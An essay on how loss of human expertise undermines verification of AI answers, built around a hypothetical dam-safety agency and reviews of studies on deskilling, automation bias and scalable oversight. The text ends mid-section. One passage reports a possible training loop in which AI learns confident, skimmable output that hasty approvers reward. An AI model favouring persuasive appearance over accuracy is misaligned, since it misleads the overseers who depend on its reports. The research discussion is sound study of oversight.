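# Whether an AI can be trusted with complex questions once human experts can no longer check it

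## What it means to check an AI, and how expertise is lost

Human verification of AI means having people look for errors in an AI system's answers before anyone acts on them. It works only while some of those people can tell a right answer from a wrong one. In many fields they learned this by doing the work themselves, and AI systems are now taking over that work. If the experts stop practising and nobody replaces them, the system may keep answering as fluently as before while errors that experts used to catch go unnoticed.

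Suppose a dam-safety agency must decide whether the reservoir behind an earth embankment dam can stay full. The dam is about seventy years old and has a town below it, but lowering the reservoir would deprive the region of much of its water supply. For ten years, an AI system has done the agency's stability analyses using drawings, inspection notes and readings from piezometers, which measure water pressure inside the embankment. This year it concludes, in a well-written sixty-page report, that the reservoir can stay full. Two engineers on the staff could still do such an analysis unaided, and both are about to retire. Their younger colleagues have only ever reviewed the AI's reports. Suppose also that the AI's conclusion is wrong because it attributed a slow rise in one piezometer's readings to a faulty instrument, when the real cause is water making a path through the embankment.

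Whether the agency notices depends on its verification capacity, meaning the ability of the people available to it to detect a specified kind of error without the AI's help. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) ties this capacity to a particular task and error, because the number of reviewers doesn't show whether any of them can find that error. The younger staff might well catch a wrong unit and still miss the error involving the piezometer. Expertise atrophy is the loss of verification capacity across a profession through lack of practice, departures and untrained successors, and the dam agency has all three problems.

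### Where experts make an AI reliable

Human experts are involved at three points, and the first is training. They write example answers for the system to learn from, and they grade the answers it produces. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people rate a system's outputs and the developer adjusts the system towards the outputs they preferred. A rater who cannot tell a rising water pressure from a broken instrument will grade what she can see, such as a clear layout and a confident tone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a potential feedback loop: if a developer counts hasty approvals as successes, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The paper does not measure this effect in a deployed system. Developers already hand part of the grading to cheaper AI judges, which saves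 scarce human time. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a technical paper on overseeing advanced AI, says that such judges will be less accurate than the expensive oversight they replace and typically weaker than the systems they grade, so someone still has to find out how often they are wrong.

Experts also write the tests and answer keys that developers and buyers use to judge an AI system. An answer key records an expert's judgement, so a test remains usable for a while after the expert retires. It becomes less reliable as practice in the field changes and new kinds of case appear that the old questions do not cover. Mistakes in the key also go uncorrected once nobody competent works through the questions. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found a harmless example of uncorrected errors.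 They asked people to answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models drawn largely from practice examinations, and believed they were the first to do so. Their pilot runs revealed recurring formatting errors, and the test's maintainers then fixed the most systematic ones. Lay readers can spot errors of that kind, but only a dam engineer would be likely to notice a wrong answer about seepage.

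Experts also check an AI in daily use, by catching errors and reporting them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient, from systemic oversight, as when a designer watches performance over many cases and eventually retrains the system. Real-time corrections can give the systemic overseer evidence. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) proposes a formal channel of this kind for medicine, in which clinicians' reports of AI errors go to a governed review and do not alter the model directly. Users who can no longer recognise errors stop reporting them, so an empty error log could mean either that the AI has stopped making mistakes or that the staff are missing them. A manager at the dam agency could easily mistake the falling number of corrections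 for an improvement in the AI.

### Four conditions that look alike from outside

Suppose a reviewer signs the dam report with the piezometer error still in it. Several quite different things could explain the signature.

She may once have been able to find the error but have since lost the skill, which is called deskilling. In an older use, the word means a reduction in the skill that a task requires. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) applies it both to that and to the erosion of a practitioner's own reasoning. Only a person's loss of a skill they once had matters here, because a job can come to need less skill while the people in it stay as able as before. In one family of accounts reviewed in *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on clinical expertise, the machine takes over the task, and the practitioner's skill atrophies without the repetition and correction that maintained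 it. The remedy is to give her unaided work again, with someone or something to tell her when she is wrong.

A younger reviewer may never have learned the skill. Writers on medical education call this never-skilling. *AI In Dental Education*, a commentary on the training of dentists, describes it as a failure to develop foundational competence because AI does too much of the reasoning during training. The commentary distinguishes this from mis-skilling, in which the learner uncritically adopts flawed patterns of reasoning from AI output. For example, a junior engineer who has read a hundred reports that blame odd readings on faulty instruments may have learned that odd readings mean faulty instruments. An engineer who never learned the skill needs full training rather than a refresher course. Full training takes longer and requires a teacher who still has the skill, so the retirement date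 of the two senior engineers matters more for him than for anyone else at the agency.

A reviewer may also have the skill but not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, without using one's own judgement. Greengrass divides the resulting errors into omission, where a person misses a problem because no alert appeared, and commission, where a person follows the system's wrong advice over their own correct judgement. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the empirical studies, found the bias in both novices and experts and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. A capable expert may also have lost situation awareness, which is up-to-date knowledge of the thing under review. An engineer who knows embankments well but has not looked at this dam for two years may know little about its current state.

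A change in how these people work may help, such as time to study the dam before deciding, or a rule that the reviewer must write down her own view before she sees the AI's, which Mitchell and colleagues list among their remedies. Teaching them more engineering would not address the problem. Accountability seems to matter as well. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites experimental evidence from 1996 that people check more carefully when they feel answerable for a decision. It also quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. His remark doesn't show that he has lost the ability to read it, but if Bainbridge's account of unused skill (below) is right, this kind of neglect eventually leads to deskilling.

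Finally, the question may be one that no human could ever have judged. Gaube and colleagues accept that human oversight may be impossible in some settings. Fewer questions are of this kind than it first appears, because several experts together can sometimes judge a question that none of them could judge alone. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) sets out a way to estimate an AI system's performance on tasks beyond any single expert, using weak supervision from labels that only identify a wrong answer. Likewise, a hydrologist and a soil engineer can each rule out some mistakes about the dam that the other would miss. If no combination of people could judge the question, practice cannot restore the ability, because nobody had it, and the only hope is a method that doesn't require it.

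Expertise atrophy is the combined effect of deskilling and never-skilling across a profession. Automation bias must be considered alongside it because both lead people to sign the same wrong reports. An agency that mistakes atrophy for inattention will buy warning banners when it needs apprenticeships. Daily output will not reveal the mistake because, as Greengrass points out, how well people perform with assistance is not a reliable sign of what they have learned. Atrophy also leaves more to work with than questions beyond all human judgement do. People could once judge these dams, so there are old analyses with known outcomes, records of past failures and, for a few years, retired engineers to consult.

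### Bainbridge's argument, and where answers differ from machines

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation erodes the skill it depends on. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote about industrial process plants, with examples from flight decks. Automatic controllers had taken over routine operation in these settings, and people stayed on to handle abnormal situations.

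She begins with the designer, who may see the operator as unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which can be an arbitrary mix. Broadly, the operator has to check that the automatic system is working and, if it is not, call someone more experienced or take over.

An operator who takes over from an automatic system needs skills that monitoring it does not exercise. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, whereas an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Physical skill deteriorates without use, so a man who has spent years monitoring may have become inexperienced again. If so, when the output swings, he also cannot easily tell whether the plant is at fault or he has misjudged his own correction. His knowledge suffers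 too, because people recall efficiently what they use often, and they develop working knowledge of a process only by using it and getting feedback on whether it was right. People retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Yet the operator has to take over when something has gone wrong and ordinary actions may not be enough, so he ought to be more skilled than average.

Bainbridge argued that people are also unreliable at monitoring. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone must notice when an alarm is broken. A harder problem is that the operator cannot check in real time that the controller is following its rules correctly, because the company installed it to do the job better than he can.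 He can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was inadequate for the job, it is unclear on what basis he could decide. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She concluded that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge based this argument on other people's studies and did not measure any loss of skill herself. She reported only "some concern" about the step that matters most for whole professions: the operators of her day had once run their plants by hand, and the automated systems relied on skills that later generations could not be expected to have. Later studies of colonoscopy and flying, which Gan and Gan review, do report weaker unaided performance among people who routinely work with automation, but they do not isolate the cause. The dam agency is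 now at the point Bainbridge had in mind, with the first generation about to leave.

The agency is worse off than Bainbridge's control room in one respect, because its AI's mistakes may stay hidden. A fault in a plant usually shows up eventually, as a temperature out of range or a product that fails inspection, and Bainbridge asked designers to make sure automatic systems "fail obviously". She worried about the exception, a controller that compensates for a developing fault and so hides the trend until it is beyond control. For an AI that answers questions, hidden failure may be normal. If it wrongly clears the dam, the reservoir may stand full for twenty years before a flood tests the embankment. And if it wrongly condemns the dam, the agency lowers the water, the dam stands, and nobody learns that it would have stood with the reservoir full. The automation may never stop and force a person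 to take over, so the staff may never discover that they no longer can.

The lack of feedback also harms experts. If knowledge grows only through use and feedback, an engineer who keeps analysing dams but never learns which analyses were wrong is using her knowledge but getting little feedback on it. She would need practice cases whose answers are already known. Written answers pose another difficulty because they come with reasons. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and Greengrass observes that a generated explanation also has to be verified.

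However, the agency has time. Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed, and much of her pessimism was about operators who had only seconds or minutes to act. An engineer can spend three weeks studying the piezometer readings, if she knows how to interpret them.

Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker judge can supervise a stronger AI system. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early statement of the problem, attributed it to a shortage of time. People could not examine every training example at length, so developers had to train on signals that were quicker to obtain but tracked what they wanted only imperfectly. Bowman and colleagues define the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the relevant skills. Proposed methods include debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. According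 to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), an earlier comparison of oversight methods across four games found that all of them succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI developer uses such protocols in production, and they expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers well before its difficulty does. Even the experiments rely on experts. In sandwiching, the design that Bowman and colleagues recommend, non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model that knows more than they do, and experts then judge whether they succeeded. Most of this research concerns an AI that improves while its judge's ability stays the same. At the dam agency, the gap would widen even if the AI never improved, because the judges' own ability would decline.

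## Testing whether experts can still find the errors

The dam agency can measure how much verification capacity its staff have left by giving them cases with known errors and counting how many they find. Gan and Gan explain how to do this using signal detection theory, the branch of statistics that deals with telling a faint signal from noise.

### Planting errors and counting false alarms

The agency starts by naming an error it needs people to catch, such as the misread piezometer. It collects old analyses that independent engineers have verified and plants the error in some of them. These are called seeded errors, and software testers have long put them in programs for the same purpose. Real mistakes would work as well, but a dam agency is unlikely to have enough proven ones. The agency then gives its reviewers cases they have not seen before and asks them which ones contain the error,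 without the AI tools they normally use.

The test cases should resemble the ones people would face if the AI failed. An AI tool may fail because the work has gradually shifted to cases it handles less well, and whoever takes over will then have to assess unfamiliar dams. A test made up of textbook embankments would overstate their ability to do that.

The agency also has to count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects every report will catch every error. Suppose one engineer flags 80 percent of the faulty analyses but also 40 percent of the sound ones, while her colleague flags 60 percent of the faulty ones and only 5 percent of the sound ones. She catches more errors than he does, but partly because she is quicker to object. The sensitivity index, written d', separates the ability to tell faulty work from sound work from this readiness to object:

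d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faulty cases that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases the reviewer flags. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 5 percent becomes −1.645. The engineer who objects readily scores about 1.1 and her colleague about 1.9. Someone who flags sound and faulty work equally often scores 0.

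Gan and Gan work through an example in which reviewers raise a false alarm on 5 percent of sound cases. The numbers come from a model, not from real reviewers.

| Who reviews | Errors found | d' | d' squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with no training in the task | 12.6% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Trained reviewers without the checker | 50.0% | 1.645 | 2.71 |
| The same reviewers with the checker | 91.1% | 2.993 | 8.96 |

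In the model, each source of evidence has a precision, which is higher when the evidence is less noisy. The precisions of independent sources add, and d' grows with the square root of their total, so each source's contribution is measured in squared d'. The checker contributes the difference between the squares, 8.96 − 2.71 = 6.25. The reviewers contribute 2.71, of which an untrained person would have managed 0.25. To find 90 percent of errors without the checker, at the same false-alarm rate, the reviewers would need a d' of 2.926, whose square is 8.56, about three times their current 2.71.

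The same reviewers could find more errors without getting better at the task. If they wrongly flagged 20 percent of sound cases, they would find 78.9 percent of the errors, but their d' would still be 1.645. An agency that reported only the number of errors found could mistake this change in caution for an improvement in skill.

The result also depends heavily on how many cases the agency uses. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of d' in this example is about 0.25, so reviewers with a true d' of 1.645 could score 1.2 or 2.1. Most of the uncertainty comes from the sound cases, because at a 5 percent false-alarm rate reviewers would wrongly flag only about five of them. Using 400 sound cases reduces the standard error to 0.16.

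Few dam agencies can set aside 200 verified analyses for a test. With 20 cases of each kind, the same approximation gives a standard error of about 0.55, and the true detection rate could lie anywhere from roughly 15 to 85 percent. The agency could pool the results of several reviewers, but it would learn little about any one of them. It could also build many short cases from single piezometer records, but these would test a narrower task than reviewing a sixty-page report.

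A good score shows only that reviewers can find the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. People who know they are being tested also probably look harder than usual, so an announced test doesn't show whether they would find the same errors in routine work. If the agency also slips cases with planted errors into that work, and removes them before anyone acts on them, it can compare the two results. Reviewers who find the piezometer error in the test but miss it in their daily work still have the skill but have stopped using it.

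### Scoring the checker as well

The agency can use the same cases to test whether reviewers make good use of a checker. It scores the checker alone, then the reviewers alone, then both together. If the reviewers and the checker bring independent evidence and the reviewers weigh it properly, the square of their joint d' should equal the sum of the squares of their separate scores. A checker with a d' of 2.5 has a square of 6.25, and adding the reviewers' 2.71 gives the 8.96 in the table. If the reviewers scored only 2.5 with the checker, they would find about 80 percent of the errors, the same as the checker alone, instead of 91 percent. Automation bias would produce a shortfall like this, because reviewers who accept whatever the checker reports add no evidence of their own.

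A shortfall can have other causes. The reviewers and the checker may rely on the same evidence and miss the same errors, which leaves the reviewers less to add. A checker that reports only "pass" or "fail" also gives them less information than a graded score would. The size of the shortfall therefore reflects both overlap and deference. To separate them, the agency needs to see how reviewers behave on cases the checker gets wrong.

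In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) describes two experiments that tested whether experts could still find errors when reading breast X-rays with AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. In the other experiment, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71 percent unaided and 39 percent with the AI.

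The ten readers had not lost their skill, because they found most of those cancers when the AI was off. Both experiments used far more AI errors than a working system would make, so the effect may be a different size in a clinic. But the experiments show that experts can miss things they are able to spot, and that an AI can mislead them by failing to flag a problem as well as by giving wrong advice.

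The agency should also retest the checker periodically on new cases from current work. If its d' has fallen, it has become worse at telling errors from correct answers, perhaps because the work has changed, though it still returns answers as usual. American hospitals had no such test for the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Sánchez, hundreds of hospitals had deployed it before anyone evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it identified 33 percent of sepsis cases and raised a false alarm in 17 percent of the other stays. This gives a d' of about 0.5, the same as the untrained people in Gan and Gan's example. Clinicians had not noticed how poorly it performed because they saw its alerts one patient at a time.

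All of these tests need somebody to determine the right answers. If the dam agency wants a set of verified cases that includes subtle errors, it should have the two senior engineers build it before they leave.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known field evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools help by marking suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. During a trial at these centres, the tool was on for some dates and off for others, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The study compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the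 tool arrived with those from the three months after, 1,443 in total, performed by 19 endoscopists who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of these procedures. Afterwards, the figure was 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the six-point drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. It remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

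The study meets the hardest requirement of Gan and Gan's test because it observed experts at work with the checker off. But nobody knows how many of the patients had an adenoma, so the adenoma detection rate is not a hit rate. It falls both when doctors miss more adenomas and when fewer patients have them. It also leaves out false alarms, so it cannot distinguish a doctor who sees less from one who has become less inclined to remove doubtful tissue.

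The mix of patients did change. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the tools arrived, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 before the AI to 1,382 after it, including those done with the tool switched on. Among patients who had unaided procedures, the later ones were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The adjustment accounts for both differences. It cannot fully account for why patients were referred, because the reason is unknown for more than a third of them. The study also has no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel wall while withdrawing the camera, so the doctors may simply have looked for less time.

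The drop also varied between centres and between endoscopists. It was largest at the two centres that had the highest rates beforehand, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good quarter to be followed by a more ordinary one. The rate fell by 15.1 points among the five female endoscopists and by 2.9 points among the 14 men, and the men's result is compatible with no change.

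Another figure is hard to explain by a simple loss of skill. In the three months after the tool arrived, doctors found an adenoma in 25.3 percent of procedures with it switched on, down from 28.4 percent before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues infer that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of these tools by comparing them with unaided work that had already got worse. A change in the patients or working conditions is at least as plausible an explanation, because it would lower the rate whether the tool was on or off.

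Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They averaged 27.6 years of experience, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. The researchers' preferred explanation is that people who get used to such tools become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without them. Such people would still have the skill but not fully use it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. Sánchez calls the finding a signal that needs confirmation and says it does not show a lasting loss.

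A later Norwegian trial looked for a lasting loss of skill and found none. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures, first without an AI tool, then with one, then without it again. They counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. The six doctors who had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial found such a polyp in 28.3 percent of procedures before using the AI, 26.7 percent while using it and 27.2 percent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. Their gain with the AI was statistically significant, but their rate afterwards, adjusted for differences between patients, was about the same as at the start.

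The lack of a significant change does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 percent to about 23, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors were still learning throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss, and some of them did very few procedures in the last phase. The doctors also judged the size of polyps by eye, so the measure is rougher than one based on laboratory results.

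Both studies can be right, because the Polish doctors were still using the tool on some days and working without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may end once the AI is gone. This would happen if the cause were a lapse of attention, or a small loss of skill that the doctors recovered within their first few dozen unaided procedures. The trial could have missed such a loss because it averaged over the whole last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held steady for three years after AI was introduced. Doctors improve or decline over three years for many reasons, so that result does not settle the matter either. Sánchez, whose last search was in August 2026, counted the Polish study as the only direct evidence on lost skill and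 so left out the Norwegian trial, which had appeared in June.

The colonoscopy studies have a more basic limitation for the dam agency, because none of the doctors went without unaided practice for long. The Polish doctors still did nearly half of their procedures without the AI after it arrived, and the Norwegian doctors used it for a limited phase. The agency's senior engineers may not have done an unaided analysis for ten years, and these studies cannot show what happens after a gap of that length.

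### Pilots and accountants

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Gan and Gan cite a simulator study by Casner and colleagues (2014), which found that pilots who rely on cockpit automation keep their manual control better than the cognitive skills they need to fly by hand. Gan and Gan also cite a 1998 review of research on skill retention, which found that unused skills decay faster in cognitive tasks, and in tasks that demand accuracy, than in physical ones. Checking a stability analysis is a cognitive task that demands accuracy, so this evidence suggests that an expert would lose that skill sooner than a physical one.

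Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) studied 126 randomly selected airline pilots who flew a precision approach by hand. Gan and Gan report that the pilots' recent practice predicted their performance more strongly than their total flying experience or the time since flight school. An agency therefore should not assume that an engineer with thirty years' experience can still do an analysis she last did by hand a decade ago. But nobody assigned the pilots to practise more or less, so those who flew by hand more often may have been better at it to begin with, or may have enjoyed it more.

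The accountants in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2023) are closer to the dam engineers, because their work is to judge figures and records. Over several years, staff at one accounting firm came to rely on software that automated part of their work, and their grasp of that work eroded. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that reliance makes both individuals and the organisation complacent, and that neither workers nor managers may notice the loss. A case study of one firm can't give a rate of decline, but it does offer a reason to test people's skills instead of asking about them, since people who haven't noticed a loss wouldn't report it.

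### Skills that never form

The evidence is stronger for people failing to acquire skills than for people losing skills they already have. An experimenter can teach something new in an afternoon and randomly choose who learns it with AI, whereas an established skill would take years to erode.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. More than half of the developers had at least seven years of coding experience, but Trio was new to them. They had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write complete solutions on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which tested whether they understood the ideas behind Trio, could read code that used it and could diagnose errors in such code.

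Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme hosted the research, reports average scores of 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without. The difference is about three quarters of a standard deviation, a measure called Cohen's d (which is different from d'). The gap was largest on questions about diagnosing errors. On average, the AI did not save the developers a significant amount of time, because some spent much of the session writing questions to it.

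Shen and Tamkin think the unaided group learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them. If so, the AI removed the part of the work that teaches people to find mistakes. This matters for verification because a person who cannot diagnose an error in code will struggle to review an AI's code. But the developers spent only about half an hour on Trio and took the quiz straight afterwards, so the experiment cannot show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month on the job. The quiz was also scored as a percentage, with no d', so it does not show how often each group would have objected to sound code.

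The way people used the AI seemed to make a large difference. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and sorted the AI users into six patterns. Average scores ranged from 65 to 86 percent in the three patterns where people thought more for themselves, for example by asking only conceptual questions, and from 24 to 39 percent in the other three. But the developers chose how to use the AI, so perhaps those who asked good questions would have done well anyway. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that the experiment shows that access to AI lowered the average score, but that the contrast between patterns is only descriptive.

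A junior engineer at the dam agency may not understand the AI's work even if he reads all of it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar situation with 54 computer science students, who built a small web game. The study randomly assigned some of them an AI agent that edited their code directly and showed each change for approval. The others used a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent's users finished faster and more accurately, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. Those who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less. When all the students had to extend their code without the agent, its users did not do much better than the others, even though they started from better code.

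The experiment also shows why an employer cannot judge from finished work whether someone is able to check it. Among students with the chatbot, those who already knew more about web programming produced more accurate code. With the agent, novices and stronger programmers produced equally accurate code, and the differences in their understanding appeared only in their answers to questions about it.

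Asking experts about their own work does not show whether they can still find the errors. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of software developers, respondents said that with AI they less often step through code with a debugger and more often lose track of what their code should do. Yet they reported finding and fixing bugs about as much as before. They may well be right about how often they do it, but their answers don't show which bugs they no longer find.

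The largest experiments have been done in schools. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils learning mathematics. Pupils who could use an unrestricted chatbot did 48 percent better on practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17 percent worse on a later exam they sat unaided. A second group used the same AI model, instructed to give hints and withhold solutions. These pupils did 127 percent better in practice, and their exam results showed no detectable loss. Because both groups used the same model, it is hard to blame the harm on AI as such, though the trial doesn't prove that the hints removed it entirely.

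Fan also describes a dataset of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform, where students had the aid in some tests but not in others. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent less time on problems that an AI could solve for them. Their scores rose in unsupervised tests and fell in supervised ones. These data are observational, but they illustrate how an institution that looked only at unsupervised scores would have concluded that its students were learning more.

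Several studies suggest that using AI can instead improve people's own skills. In a supervised trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, which Fan also reviews, access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who asked the assistant to explain concepts benefited most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access. In another trial, with 968 participants, people who practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them improved by almost a full standard deviation.

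There is also field evidence of lasting gains. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied customer-support agents who worked with an AI that suggested replies. The less experienced agents gained most. During system outages, agents who had used the AI still worked faster than they had before it arrived, so they had evidently learned something from it. But support agents, unlike dam engineers, soon find out from the customer if a reply has not helped. The study also measured how well agents produced answers, not whether they could spot a wrong suggestion.

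On balance, the experiments suggest that people who let an AI do the thinking in a task they have not yet mastered often become less able to do it alone. The study that looked at error diagnosis found the largest loss in that skill. The agency's younger engineers are among those at risk. People who use the AI for explanations, hints or criticism often keep their skills and sometimes improve them.

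### A study that could isolate the cause

To explain expertise atrophy fully, researchers would have to show that automation reduces practice, that less practice makes people worse at detecting errors, and that this decline explains the errors they miss. None of these studies follows the same people through all three steps. Budzyń and colleagues saw detection fall, but they did not measure effort, and the doctors kept practising. The studies of pilots link practice to performance but do not control who practised. The learning experiments control who gets the AI, but they test skills that people were only beginning to learn.

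Fan points out that even in the randomised trials, experimenters can decide which version of an AI a person gets but not how much of the thinking that person then does. Someone with a hint-giving tutor may ignore the hints, and someone with an unrestricted chatbot may check every line. The trials therefore show that the version of the AI matters. It is plausible that it matters because of who does the thinking, and this fits the pattern of results, but nobody has randomised the thinking itself.

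Gan and Gan propose a study of working teams that would come closer. It needs a recurring task in which experts can establish the right answers or plant errors. All the teams eventually receive an AI checking tool, but at different times and in random order, which is called a stepped-wedge design. Before any team gets the tool, the researchers measure how well its members detect errors. During the rollout, they record how much unaided work each person does, how much training they receive and how much they rely on the tool. At intervals, they take the tool away and test everyone again on new cases.

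The staggered start separates the effect of the tool from the effects of other changes in the same months. Suppose the Polish centres had adopted their AI in a random order over two years. When the country suspended screening, the patients would have changed at every centre, including those still waiting for the tool. A fall in detection would have pointed to the suspension if it occurred at every centre, and to the AI if it occurred only where doctors had the tool. The analysis must still account for changes over time, because more teams have the tool later in the study. Neighbouring teams should also start together, so that habits do not spread from teams with the tool to teams without it.

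To test whether lost practice explains any decline, the researchers would use a second random draw to choose which teams receive extra training, meant to replace the unaided work that the tool had taken over. If detection fell only in the teams without the training, lack of practice would be the likely cause. The researchers would have to check that the training worked, because the same number of hours in a classroom might not teach people as much. To see whether people were merely paying less attention, they could also compare detection rates in announced tests with those for errors seeded in daily work, as the dam agency might.

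Such a study would have to be large. In Gan and Gan's illustration, reviewers' squared d' falls by about 0.37 in one period, but one test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures it with a standard error of about 0.8. Researchers would need to test roughly 40 reviewers before and after the period for the average loss to reach twice its standard error. They could also wait longer between tests to let more of the skill fade. They could then use repeated scores and the records of practice and training to estimate how much of the reviewers' ability survives each period without practice. Random error in each score would make the ability look less durable than it is, so Gan and Gan recommend splitting the test cases in half and using the scores from one half to correct those from the other.

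The results could contradict the theory. Organisations have reasons to cut practice when a checker works well, but the reviewers' unaided scores might hold steady anyway, which would mean the skill fades slowly in that kind of work. Or a modest amount of training might be enough to keep the scores up, so an organisation could rely on its checker and still be able to manage without it. The tests might also show that the reviewers and the checker miss the same errors, in which case their separate scores would overstate how much protection the organisation has when both approve an analysis.

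## Why institutions let expertise run down, and what that does to the AI

The dam agency could have reached its present state without anyone being careless. Its managers may have known for ten years that unused skills fade, and still concluded every year that the money would do more good elsewhere. Researchers have recently built several models in which each employer or engineer makes a sensible choice and a profession still loses its expertise. These models use illustrative numbers, so they show how expertise could run down but not how quickly it will.

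### A better checker makes skill worth less

Gan and Gan model an organisation that decides in each period how much to spend on its reviewers' skill. It can have people do part of the routine work by hand, or it can pay for separate training. Without either, the reviewers lose 15 percent of their trained skill per period. They work with an automated checker that is unavailable 20 percent of the time. The organisation bears the full cost of every error that gets through. Its managers foresee the loss of skill, though managers at the accounting firm studied by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues may not have.

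The result follows because the reviewers and the checker each add to the squared d' in the d' test. Detection cannot exceed 100 percent, so when most errors are already being found, more evidence catches few others. Suppose the reviewers wrongly flag 5 percent of sound cases, and training raises their own squared d' from 2.25 to 3.25. The share of errors found would rise from 44 to 56 percent if they worked alone, from 68 to 76 percent with a weak checker that contributes 2.25, and from 99.6 to 99.7 percent with a strong checker that contributes 16. The training costs the same each time, so the organisation with the strong checker buys less of it.

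Gan and Gan simulate three organisations that differ only in their checkers. In each, the checker works for a long period and then fails.

| Checker | Routine practice kept | Errors found while the checker works | Errors found when it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
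| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

At first, the reviewers who had the strong checker do little better than people with no training. They have stopped practising altogether because doing routine work by hand is expensive when a machine could do it. The organisation still pays for a little separate training because the first small amount is cheap.

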